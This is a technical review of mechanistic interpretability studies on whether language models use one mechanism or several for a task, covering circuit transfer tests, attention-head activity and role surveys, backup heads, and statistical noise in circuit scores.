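Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the standard faithfulness test may not reveal when a dataset mixes mechanisms. They combined prompts from two unrelated tasks and looked for a single circuit.

One task was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. For each set of 600 prompts, Rai and colleagues scored the connections in Llama 3.1 8B with a refined version of edge attribution patching, averaged the scores over the prompts and kept the top 5%. They measured faithfulness on separate test prompts:

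| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task. (A negative score means the circuit does worse than the model with every component ablated.) But the circuit from the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Its apparent improvement on entity binding, from 0.60 to 0.70, is about the size of the sampling noise.

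The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Across all the task pairs, models, mixing proportions and scoring methods that Rai and colleagues tried, 88% to 99% of the mixed circuits' connections belonged to at least one single-task circuit. This is largely what averaging should produce, since a connection with low scores on both tasks will also have a low average. The 5% size limit was also generous, allowing some 50,000 of the about one million connections that Llama 3.1 8B has in this kind of graph.

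High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a model uses a single mechanism. But mixing doesn't always produce this result. With the cruder, original version of edge attribution patching, the circuit for the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had essentially captured only addition. Seven of the nine task pairs tested with that version still showed the main pattern, as did the one pair tested by ablating connections directly, in GPT-2 small.

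A circuit found on mixed prompts can capture a task that supplies fewer than half of them. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed indirect object prompts with prompts that involve completing repeated sequences. When indirect object prompts made up 30% of the data, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful as a dedicated indirect object circuit. At 40%, the two were equally faithful. Averaging is more likely to dilute the scores of a mechanism that occurs on only a few prompts.

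### Circuits that work on one version of a task and fail on another

Rai and colleagues next asked whether prompts from a single task can also need different circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of name but keeping the problem the same. They found a circuit for each variant and ran a transfer test on 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a transfer as failed if the other variant's circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise in the test prompts.

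| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The outcome depends on the task. Sequence-completion circuits always transferred, while most indirect object circuits transferred in only one direction.

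The largest failures came from changing which item the prompt asks about. With eight objects in eight boxes, Qwen's circuit for questions about the eighth object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions. The circuit for questions about the first object scored only 0.27 on the eighth-object questions, although the two kinds of prompt differ only in the box they name at the end. The circuits share fewer connections as the positions get further apart, with a Jaccard index between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. This gradual decline could come from a mixture of mechanisms whose proportions change with position, and there is no obvious point at which to divide the prompts into two groups.

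One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The first variant's mechanism may include everything the second variant needs, plus something extra. In Llama, the circuit for indirect object prompts with three names also works on prompts with two, but the two-name circuit scores only 0.57 on three-name prompts, where the three-name circuit scores 0.98. Harder prompts would naturally need additional parts. Alternatively, as Rai and colleagues also mention, the mechanisms may be distinct but overlap, and one circuit may happen to contain enough of the other.

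In GPT-2, circuits transferred well between the two name orders in only one direction. The circuit from prompts with the repeated name first scored 0.55 on the other order, close to the 0.59 of that order's own circuit. The circuit from the other order scored 0.52 on prompts with the repeated name first, well below the 0.85 of their own circuit. This fits what Franco and colleagues found but can't confirm it, because these circuits show which components are connected, not which signals pass between them. A connection that carries opposed signals in the two orders counts as the same connection.

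Failure in both directions is the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of the seven cases, one in each of the three models, come from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2, the borrowed circuits fell short by 27 and 13 percentage points. The label prompts end with the word "Person", which has already appeared before both labels. An induction head could respond to that repetition, which is absent from the prompts with ordinary names.

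The counts depend on how Rai and colleagues defined failure. Their definition allows for sampling noise in the test prompts but not for variation in the circuits themselves. Two circuits found from separate halves of one variant's prompts have a Jaccard index of only 0.58. That is barely higher than the median for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) or one way (0.55), so some of the smaller failures may come from the search for circuits. The median for pairs that failed both ways was 0.45.

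Second, only a shortfall counts as failure. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects had a faithfulness of 1.98 on lists of two, which means that it produced almost twice the full model's logit difference. It passed the test, even though it reproduces the model's behaviour badly. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, propose a measure that treats overshooting and undershooting alike. With $f$ for ordinary faithfulness, it is

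$$1 - \min(|1 - f|,\ 1)$$

On this measure the same circuit would score 0.02. Some of the 43 two-way transfers might therefore fail a stricter test.

Rai and colleagues go on to group prompts automatically by their connection scores before looking for circuits. Without this step, researchers have to guess in advance which differences between prompts matter.

### Whether to study templates or give up on complete task circuits

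Different templates can produce circuits with almost nothing in common. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject-verb agreement, in which the model must continue a phrase such as "The book on the table" with a singular verb. They took 1,000 prompts from several templates, found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, and compared every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, but the overlap between groups was close to zero.

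The overlap within groups is evidence that the differences between groups aren't just noise in the single-prompt circuits, since noise would make circuits from the same group differ too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found that circuits depended on the prompt template in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, for the indirect object task and the task of giving a later year. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues' work on the copying task suggests that circuits with no shared connections can still compute the same thing.

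One proposed remedy is to train models with most of their weights set to zero. Earlier work found that such sparse models have smaller circuits, which might force them to handle all templates in the same way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested this on two small coding tasks, using sparse models trained on code, and found that different templates still had different circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks also increased, by a comparable amount for one of the coding tasks. A model with fewer working parts has to reuse them more often, so greater overlap needn't mean that it has merged its methods for one task.

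Both groups reject the idea of one averaged circuit per task, but they draw different conclusions. Franco and colleagues study the circuit for each prompt, group prompts with similar circuits, and examine one representative circuit from each group in detail. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that people can phrase a task in endless ways, so nobody can test every template. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and that changing a known circuit may have unexpected effects on new prompts. In one example, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another.

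The main question is whether new templates keep producing new circuits. Franco and colleagues' 30 combinations of wording and name order produced only two main clusters in GPT-2, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher's agreement templates also formed two groups. If the number of groups levels off as researchers add templates, a short list of circuits could cover most of a task. Pythia's many clusters and Gemma's lack of clear ones are less encouraging. Neither team reports how the number of clusters grows with the number of templates, and measuring this would be the most useful experiment for settling the disagreement.

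Even if the number did level off, the objection about interventions would still partly hold. An untested template could activate an unknown circuit, and an average over the tested templates would not reveal it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest using the similarity of circuits across templates as a rough guide to how far to trust an intervention. They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts for which the model uses the same circuit. That would make an average over a task more meaningful, but researchers would have to find the circuits before they could define the task.

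They also make the broader, more speculative claim that a model with several methods for one task is less intelligent than it could be, because it has failed to compress the task into a single rule. But a model might benefit from having a method that takes little compute for common phrasings and a general one for the rest, and none of these experiments measures what resources the extra circuits use or what they contribute.

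Other researchers had already found several mechanisms within tasks that people describe with one name. Rai and colleagues list three examples:

- Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" and not a single algorithm.
- Chughtai and colleagues found that factual recall adds up contributions from several independent mechanisms.
- Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where earlier work had described a single circuit.

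In the factual recall case, several mechanisms contribute to the same answer, so an average might describe every prompt correctly and still combine several computations in one number. This differs from the problem that arises when a model uses one mechanism on some prompts and another on the rest.

### What it costs to explain a single prompt

ACC++ makes it practical to trace thousands of prompts, at least in small models. Tracing one prompt takes about 5 to 10 seconds on CPUs for GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M. For Gemma-2 2B it takes about a minute on a data-centre GPU, so all 3,000 prompts would take about 50 hours on one GPU. Describing the signals in words is much slower. Franco and colleagues needed about five days to label and test some 51,000 signals, which came from only 100 prompts in the three models.

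Anthropic's circuit tracing (2025) also explains what a model does on individual prompts. It replaces parts of the model with a separately trained network whose internal features are easier to interpret. These features describe computations in finer detail than whole heads and layers do, but Wu and Barez point out that the replacement is expensive to train and that such replacements often fail to reproduce the original model's activations accurately. Franco and colleagues compared circuit tracing with ACC++ on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Unlike the Anthropic analysis, ACC++ identified the individual heads and feed-forward layers involved in Gemma-2 2B. These include a head in layer 18 that attends from the end of the prompt to "Dallas" and carries information about "Austin".

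Wu and Barez look for circuits inside the original model, as ACC++ does, but judge them by whether they reproduce the model's answer. They found that the usual scoring methods work worse on single prompts than on whole datasets. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, circuits for single indirect object prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. A circuit based on scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance across the dataset. For astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the standard method needed about a quarter of all connections in Llama 3.2 1B before it outperformed a random choice of connections.

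They attribute this partly to noise in the gradients. On a single prompt, a connection can get a high score by chance, and averaging over many prompts reduces such errors. A researcher who scores prompts separately to see how they differ will therefore also see some apparent differences that are only noise.

Their solution is to generate many candidate circuits and keep the best one. On MMLU questions, the resulting circuits contained 1.3% of the model's connections and recovered about 60% of its performance on average. The computation required grows with the number of candidates, and a high score is less impressive when it is the best of many attempts on one question than when it comes from a single attempt.

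The idea came from an indirect object prompt on which the standard method failed in GPT-2 small. Circuits found from paraphrases of that prompt reproduced the model's answer to the original, but the circuit found from the original did not. For that prompt at least, the circuits differed because of scoring errors, so the difference is no evidence that GPT-2 handled the paraphrases differently.

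## Surveys of what heads do across ordinary text and many tasks

The previous experiments used prompts from templates that researchers wrote to bring out one behaviour. Ordinary text requires that behaviour only occasionally, and the rest of the time a head that performs it does something else or almost nothing. The head's average score on ordinary text therefore depends heavily on how often it is active.

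### Heads that are idle on some inputs

Attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add can't set them all to zero. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a head instead puts almost all its attention on the first token of the text, whose value vector is close to zero, and so writes almost nothing to the residual stream. The paper calls the head dormant in this state, and active when it attends to other tokens and writes something substantial.

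They first studied this in a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy, which has 64 characters and a special start token. After most characters, the next one is a random draw from a fixed table of probabilities based on Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger.

A transformer with one head and one feed-forward layer learned the task almost perfectly. The head attended to the previous character at triggers and mostly to the start token elsewhere. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head, predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing, while the other predictions stayed as good as before.

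A single rule can produce both states. In one layer of OLMo 7B, an open model, Guo and colleagues found that the raw match with the first token hardly varied from one current token to another. Write $b$ for this match and $m_j$ for the matches with the other tokens. The first token's attention weight is then

$$a_{\text{first}} = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{m_j}}$$

If $b$ is constant, it acts as a threshold. If $b$ is 8 and 100 other tokens each have a match of 0, the first token gets 97% of the attention. Adding one token with a match of 12 reduces the first token's share to 2%. The head's per-input scores would fall into two clusters even though the head followed the same rule on every input, which is effect heterogeneity without mechanism heterogeneity.

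In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 was active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Zeroing it made the model much worse at predicting the code but hardly changed how well it predicted the articles. The head's average effect on a general collection of text would therefore depend mainly on how much code the collection contained. Many other heads also changed with context. Guo and colleagues chose this one because it was easy to interpret which text activated it, so it is probably a cleaner case than most.

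### Different scores for inactivity

Estimates of how many heads are idle depend on the definition. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores on 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six of the scores measure:

- the average attention on the first token
- how concentrated the attention is on a few tokens
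- the size of the first token's value vector
- the average size of the value vectors
- the size of the head's output at the last position
- the average size of its output over all positions

The other six divide each of these by the average for the head's layer.

For Llama 3.1 8B, they set the thresholds so that each score flagged about 10% of heads on 100 educational web texts. The highest Jaccard index between the heads flagged by any two scores was 0.58, which means that two lists of equal length would share only 73% of their heads. One pair with this index differed only in whether output size was measured at the last position or averaged over all positions.

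To test whether the flagged heads were inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed them while the models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and chose the heads separately for each input. On average, the models could lose more than 12% of their heads and still score within 1% of their original accuracy. The first-token score alone would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, partly because a head can write almost nothing by attending to several tokens with small value vectors. The most reliable score was average output size relative to the layer, which ranked first for eight models and in the top three for 13.

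The heads that make up the 12% change with the input, so a head that is idle on one question may be necessary for the next. Gains and losses on individual questions may also cancel out in the average accuracy.

### How many jobs a head does

Many heads have more than one use even when they are active. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally has one recognisable meaning. They examined the features associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by hand and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

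The estimate depends on what a person considers unrelated, since copying names and copying numbers could count as two roles or one. The method may also favour splitting one role into several. Luger and colleagues point out that each feature of this kind writes in a single direction, whereas a head that copies tokens writes in a different direction for each token. The autoencoder therefore divides copying into many features, and the analyst has to recognise that they belong together.

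In *HeadVis*, Luger and colleagues collected the pairs of tokens between which a head moves the most information, then plotted the head's query, key and output vectors for those pairs along the directions in which they varied most. If the points form separate clusters, the head may have separate jobs.

All three plots of the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 show three clusters, one for line breaks, one for the pieces of long words and one for years. An analyst who saw only the attention patterns could have described all three as a single behaviour, "attend to where the current unit began". The clusters are evidence against that description, and Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the three behaviours are unrelated. They still treat the plots only as a source of hypotheses, because the directions in which the vectors vary most may have no influence on attention, and two behaviours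 may differ only in directions that the plots leave out.

Their second case was a head that earlier work had linked to answering multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question, and its vectors formed one continuous cloud. In multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, the head appeared to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. The features involved differed each time. Several "relevant content" features were almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them to similar directions. When Luger and colleagues ran the same check on the line-width head's years behaviour, the most similar features were all about years.

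Their best guess is that this second head has one general job, but they examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest. Someone who grouped the head's features by topic might well have listed three unrelated roles. The 90% estimate for GPT-2 small is therefore good evidence that narrow labels usually fail, but weaker evidence that most heads use several mechanisms.

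A score can also be too narrow to detect variants of the same behavior. The induction score counts only exact repeats of a token. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. It matched the rhyme, then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages or matched opposites.

For a third head, a rule that works well on prompts written to test it only partly describes what the head does on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other cities. But many of the ordinary texts on which the head was active didn't fit this pattern, and some weren't about places.

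In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below the original, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention.

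Luger and colleagues propose a test that would depend less on the analyst, though they haven't yet run it. A researcher would build three new heads, each with one of the line-width head's behaviours, and check whether the three together reproduce its output.

### One rule with effects of both signs

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit, where it lowers the logit of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues, 2023) explains this by a rule that the head follows throughout the model's training text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. The rule accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact, which supports the paper's description of one main role but leaves almost a quarter unexplained.

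On indirect object prompts, the earlier layers predict "Mary", which is in the prompt and is the right answer, so the head reduces the logit difference. On other text, the repeated word may be the wrong answer, and the same rule then increases the logit difference. Suppose there are two candidate words, the rule applies to a share $q$ of inputs, and the head lowers the repeated word's logit by $c$ each time. If the repeated word is right in a share $r$ of those cases, the head's average effect on the logit difference is

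$$\mu = q\,c\,(1 - 2r)$$

The head's average score is negative when the repeated word is usually right and positive when it is usually wrong. On indirect object prompts, the repeated word is almost always right ($r$ is close to 1), so researchers who studied only such tasks found a head that seemed to make the model's predictions worse.

*Copy Suppression* concludes that the head improves the model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. This can make the head look harmful on one measure and useful on another. As an invented example, suppose the earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 90%, although it is right only 60% of the time, and the head lowers the probability to 60%. With two candidate words, the averages are:

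| | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Prediction loss (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The head lowers the average logit difference because the repeated word is right more often than not. It also lowers the loss, because a confident wrong prediction adds much more to the loss than a slightly less confident right one. Two researchers who each measured only one of these could reach opposite conclusions about whether the head helps the model.

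Causal head gating, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2025, sorts heads by their effect on a whole task. It trains a gate on each head's output, once with slight pressure to keep the gates open and once with slight pressure to close them. A head counts as facilitating if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and as interfering if its gate closes despite the pressure to stay open. If the gate follows the pressure in both runs, the head counts as irrelevant.

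These labels apply to a head on a particular task. A copy-suppression head would probably count as interfering on a task where the answer usually repeats a word from the prompt, and as facilitating on a task where repeating one is a likely mistake. The gates are also the same for every prompt in the task, so an interfering head may still help on some prompts.

### Head profiles that stay stable across documents

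Some head scores change little from one text to another. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, studied 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, a range that extends well beyond the small models in most of these experiments. For a text of $n$ tokens, they define the marginal attention of head $h$ to position $j$ as

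$$m_j(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \ge j} a_{i,j}\,\lVert x_j W_V W_O \rVert$$

A head's total is the average attention it pays to each position $j$, multiplied by the size of what it writes from there and summed over all positions. Its share is this total divided by the total for all heads. A model's per-head profile is the list of these shares.

Maiorca and colleagues studied which tokens receive attention in 850 documents, and studied the heads on 170 of these, ten from each of 17 kinds of text. A model's per-head profile on one document had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with its average profile on the other 169. Individual heads in different models don't correspond, so the comparison between models grouped heads by depth. Even so, the correlation between models with different architectures was only 0.37. The per-head profile therefore depends mostly on the model. The tokens that get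 the most attention in a document, however, were largely the same across models. Each model's ranking of tokens had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others.

A correlation of 0.95 is compatible with some heads switching between active and dormant. If each head's score were a fixed amount plus a random amount for each document, the standard deviation of the random amount could be a third of the standard deviation of the fixed amounts across heads. A few heads could vary much more if the rest varied less. Each score also covers a whole document, so it doesn't show variation between positions. Two documents can have the same profile even if a head attends to different kinds of token in each.

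In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar stability in causal scores, but on a narrow range of tasks. They wanted to convert most of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B to linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory and needs less compute. Linear attention is worse at exact retrieval, so they needed to know which heads should keep ordinary attention.

They scored each of the model's 448 heads by activation patching, using pairs of long prompts that differed only in the hidden fact. They held the outputs of later attention layers fixed so that other heads couldn't compensate, and traced which earlier heads provided input to the important ones.

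A ranking based on six samples had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with one based on 32 samples. Only 29 heads were critical for retrieval from long texts, while Tan and colleagues classed 407 as replaceable. Disabling the few highest-ranked heads reduced retrieval from nearly perfect to a small fraction, and disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did far less harm.

Six samples were enough partly because they all came from five similar retrieval tests. Even among these tests, the critical heads differed more when the hidden fact was a long random identifier than when it was a number. Tan and colleagues allowed for such differences by multiplying each head's score by the share of tests in which it passed the threshold, which favours heads that matter in most tests over heads that matter a great deal in one. They also found that the set of top heads was more stable than their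 exact ranks.

### Why an average can be enough for compression

Tan and colleagues used the ranking in a way that tolerates errors. By default, they kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads, or 112, almost four times the number that were critical for retrieval. They then retrained the model, which gave the converted heads a chance to adapt. Choosing heads by the ranking still helped. On texts longer than the original model's normal limit, the model found a single hidden fact 82% of the time with the chosen heads, compared with 63% when they kept a fixed quarter of the heads in every layer and 33% when they chose heads at random from the whole model.

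The goal of compression is usually a good average score on a benchmark, which makes average head scores the natural guide. If heads acted independently, removing a set $R$ of them would lower the average logit difference by the sum of their average effects:

$$\text{average drop} = \sum_{h \in R} \mu(h)$$

This is only an approximation, because real heads interact, as the backup name movers do. Under it, the designer doesn't need to know what a head computes or how its effect varies between inputs. Removing a head that is essential on only 1% of inputs can lower accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so removing it may be reasonable, but an explanation of the model's mechanism has to cover that 1% too.

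Even for compression, a stable score can measure the wrong thing. Maiorca and colleagues used per-head profiles to decide how many of its stored keys and values each head should keep. Profiles from ordinary reading gave worse results than a standard method that sets the allocation separately for each document. Profiles from a second pass, in which the model repeated the document, worked much better because they measured what the model would need to look up when processing later tokens. With these profiles and a sixteenth of the usual memory, Qwen3-8B scored 73.3 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 46.5 for the standard method. Both kinds of profile were stable across documents.

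Marginal attention, autoencoder features and cluster plots, like attention weights, describe a head's activity but can't establish whether the model depends on the head. Tan and colleagues note that later layers may override a head that attends strongly to the right token, and that a head that spreads its attention widely may carry the decisive signal. Zeroing a head, as Guo and colleagues did, can show that the model relies on it, but not which signals the head reads or how it uses them.

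## When differences between inputs do not show different mechanisms

Two inputs can produce different scores or different circuits even if the model handles both the same way. The measurement may be noisy, the model may have several interchangeable routes to the answer, or one mechanism may run more strongly on one input. Much of the evidence that models use several mechanisms for one task comes from comparing circuits, and recent work gives good reasons not to rely on these comparisons alone.

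### Circuits that differ with word frequency

Bayat Makou and colleagues make the strongest case with their copying task, in which a model has to continue a repeated list of random words. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data and built each prompt from a single band, except in a control condition that drew on all four bands in their natural proportions. They used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths, so the bands differed mainly in frequency. The same rule solves the task for rare and common words.

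The circuits come from ACDC, an automatic method that starts with the whole model and tests one connection at a time. It replaces what the connection carries with the value from a comparison prompt, and deletes the connection if this barely changes the output. Running ACDC on five Pythia models, with five conditions and three fresh samples of prompts per condition, produced 75 circuits.

At first sight the circuits look specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest of the models, circuits for the rarest words contained 3.2% of the model's connections and circuits for the commonest words 2.5%. Only 27% of the connections were common to all five conditions. But the comparison looks different next to circuits from repeated samples of the same band:

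| Model | Overlap, same band (Jaccard) | Overlap, different bands (Jaccard) | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Two circuits for the same frequency band differ almost as much as two circuits for different bands, so most of the structural difference is unrelated to frequency. The extra difference between bands is small, though statistically reliable in every model. Each circuit also works nearly as well on the other conditions as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

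The averages in the last column hide one exception. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of answers right on the two commoner bands, but circuits from the commoner bands got only 72% right on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of what is in the smaller ones. That is plausible, because the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models when they repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger. Still, a loss of 20 points means the smaller circuits lack something the model needs to handle rare words.

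The connections that ACDC found under all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Including connections found under at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. So the models do have a common set of connections that is sufficient for the task, but ACDC doesn't always find all of it.

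Another test added to the strict core the connections that ACDC had found for one band only. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others, whereas adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. The 76-point gain closes the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Yet these connections add almost nothing once the connections shared by most conditions are in place. Redundant routes would explain both results, because either set of connections could complete the core, and adding the other would then make little difference.

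Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at a prompt's last position with the one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because the swap worked best late in the network (at layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M, for example), where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The test therefore shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but shows much less about how the model found it.

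A method that never detects different mechanisms would also have given these results, so the study included a positive control. The control used ten small transformers trained on a task with two rules and a cue at the start of each prompt. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on feed-forward layers, and the full procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated samples of one rule, and adding one rule's connections gave no benefit on the other.

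The control shows that the method isn't completely insensitive. But it separates attention heads from feed-forward layers, which is about as clean a separation as possible, so it doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler one, such as a head that reads different signals through the same connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that they didn't test for specialisation inside components. ACDC also keeps or deletes each connection at all token positions at once, so it could miss differences between bands that use the same connection at different positions. The main experiments cover one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. Depending on the model, they could have missed an advantage below 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that some structural differences may well be real, but that finding a structural difference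 isn't enough to establish that it is.

A model is also unusually likely to use a single mechanism for inputs that differ in word frequency. By contrast, differences in name order and sentence template, which produced the clusters of circuits in other experiments, change the problem the model has to solve, at least slightly.

### Backup heads and interchangeable routes

If a model has redundant routes to an answer, ACDC can find different circuits even when the model does the same thing every time. Suppose either of two routes, A and B, is enough to produce the answer. ACDC tests A first and removes it, because deleting it has little effect while B still works. B is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. In another sample of prompts, the effect of deleting A happens to fall just above the threshold, so ACDC keeps A and removes B instead. The two circuits share nothing, although both routes ran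 on every prompt.

The connections that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for only one band fit this account. On an independent importance score, most of them ranked below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while the connections common to all conditions ranked well above it. Only 1% to 2% of the single-band connections appeared in all three samples.

Backup behaviour, like that of the heads that take over from GPT-2 small's ablated name movers, causes a related problem for the scores of individual heads. *The Hydra Effect* likewise found that when researchers ablated an important component, others increased their contributions. How much they make up can vary from prompt to prompt. In this invented example, a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference on both prompts:

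| | Head's own contribution | Extra contribution from backups after ablation | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The ablation score is nine times larger on the second prompt, although the head did the same thing on both. The backups cause all of the difference. A researcher can detect this by comparing the ablation score with the head's direct output score, which is 2.0 on both prompts. Another option is to hold later heads at their normal outputs during the ablation, as Tan and colleagues did when they ranked retrieval heads.

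The direct score leaves out whatever the head contributes through later layers, and holding later heads fixed removes that contribution along with the compensation. Ablating the head and its suspected backups together gives a better idea of what the group does, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of heads.

Whether redundancy counts as several mechanisms depends on whether both routes run on every prompt or the model switches between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results directly support the claims that ACDC is unstable and that several minimal circuits are equally good. They are also consistent with the model having several independent routes, but showing this would have required ablating several of the alternative circuits to see which combinations break the behaviour.

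### Noise in the scores and in the circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much of the variation between inputs remains when the scores are exact. An exact score requires replacing a connection's activation and rerunning the model. They estimated that this takes two runs for each connection on each prompt, or about 65,000 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small, so they computed exact scores only for that model, on the indirect object task and the task of giving a later year.

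The standard deviation of the exact scores was often about half their mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching, a fast method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's causal effect is volatile, and that edge attribution patching makes it look more volatile than it is.

Given the exact figure, a connection's effect has the same sign on most prompts, though its strength varies. By Cantelli's inequality, a connection with that spread can have a zero or reversed effect on at most 20% of prompts. If the standard deviation equaled the mean, the limit would be 50%. A researcher with only the fast estimates could therefore suspect widespread sign changes that the exact scores would rule out.

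The fast estimates generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact scores, but their means had shrunk proportionally more. For example, an exact mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 might become an estimated mean of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.36, which raises the ratio of standard deviation to mean from 0.5 to 1.2. Random noise alone would have increased the standard deviation. Some of the extra relative variation therefore comes from a systematic underestimate, which averaging over more prompts won't correct.

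Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits repeatedly, varying the prompts. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits (Jaccard) | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling one dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

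Resampling here means drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and, in a large dataset, about 37% don't appear at all. Strangely, this disturbed the circuits more than rewording every prompt did. The rows aren't quite comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, circuits for that task disagreed with the model on about three quarters of prompts, so leaving the task out probably accounts for part of the low error rate in the last row.

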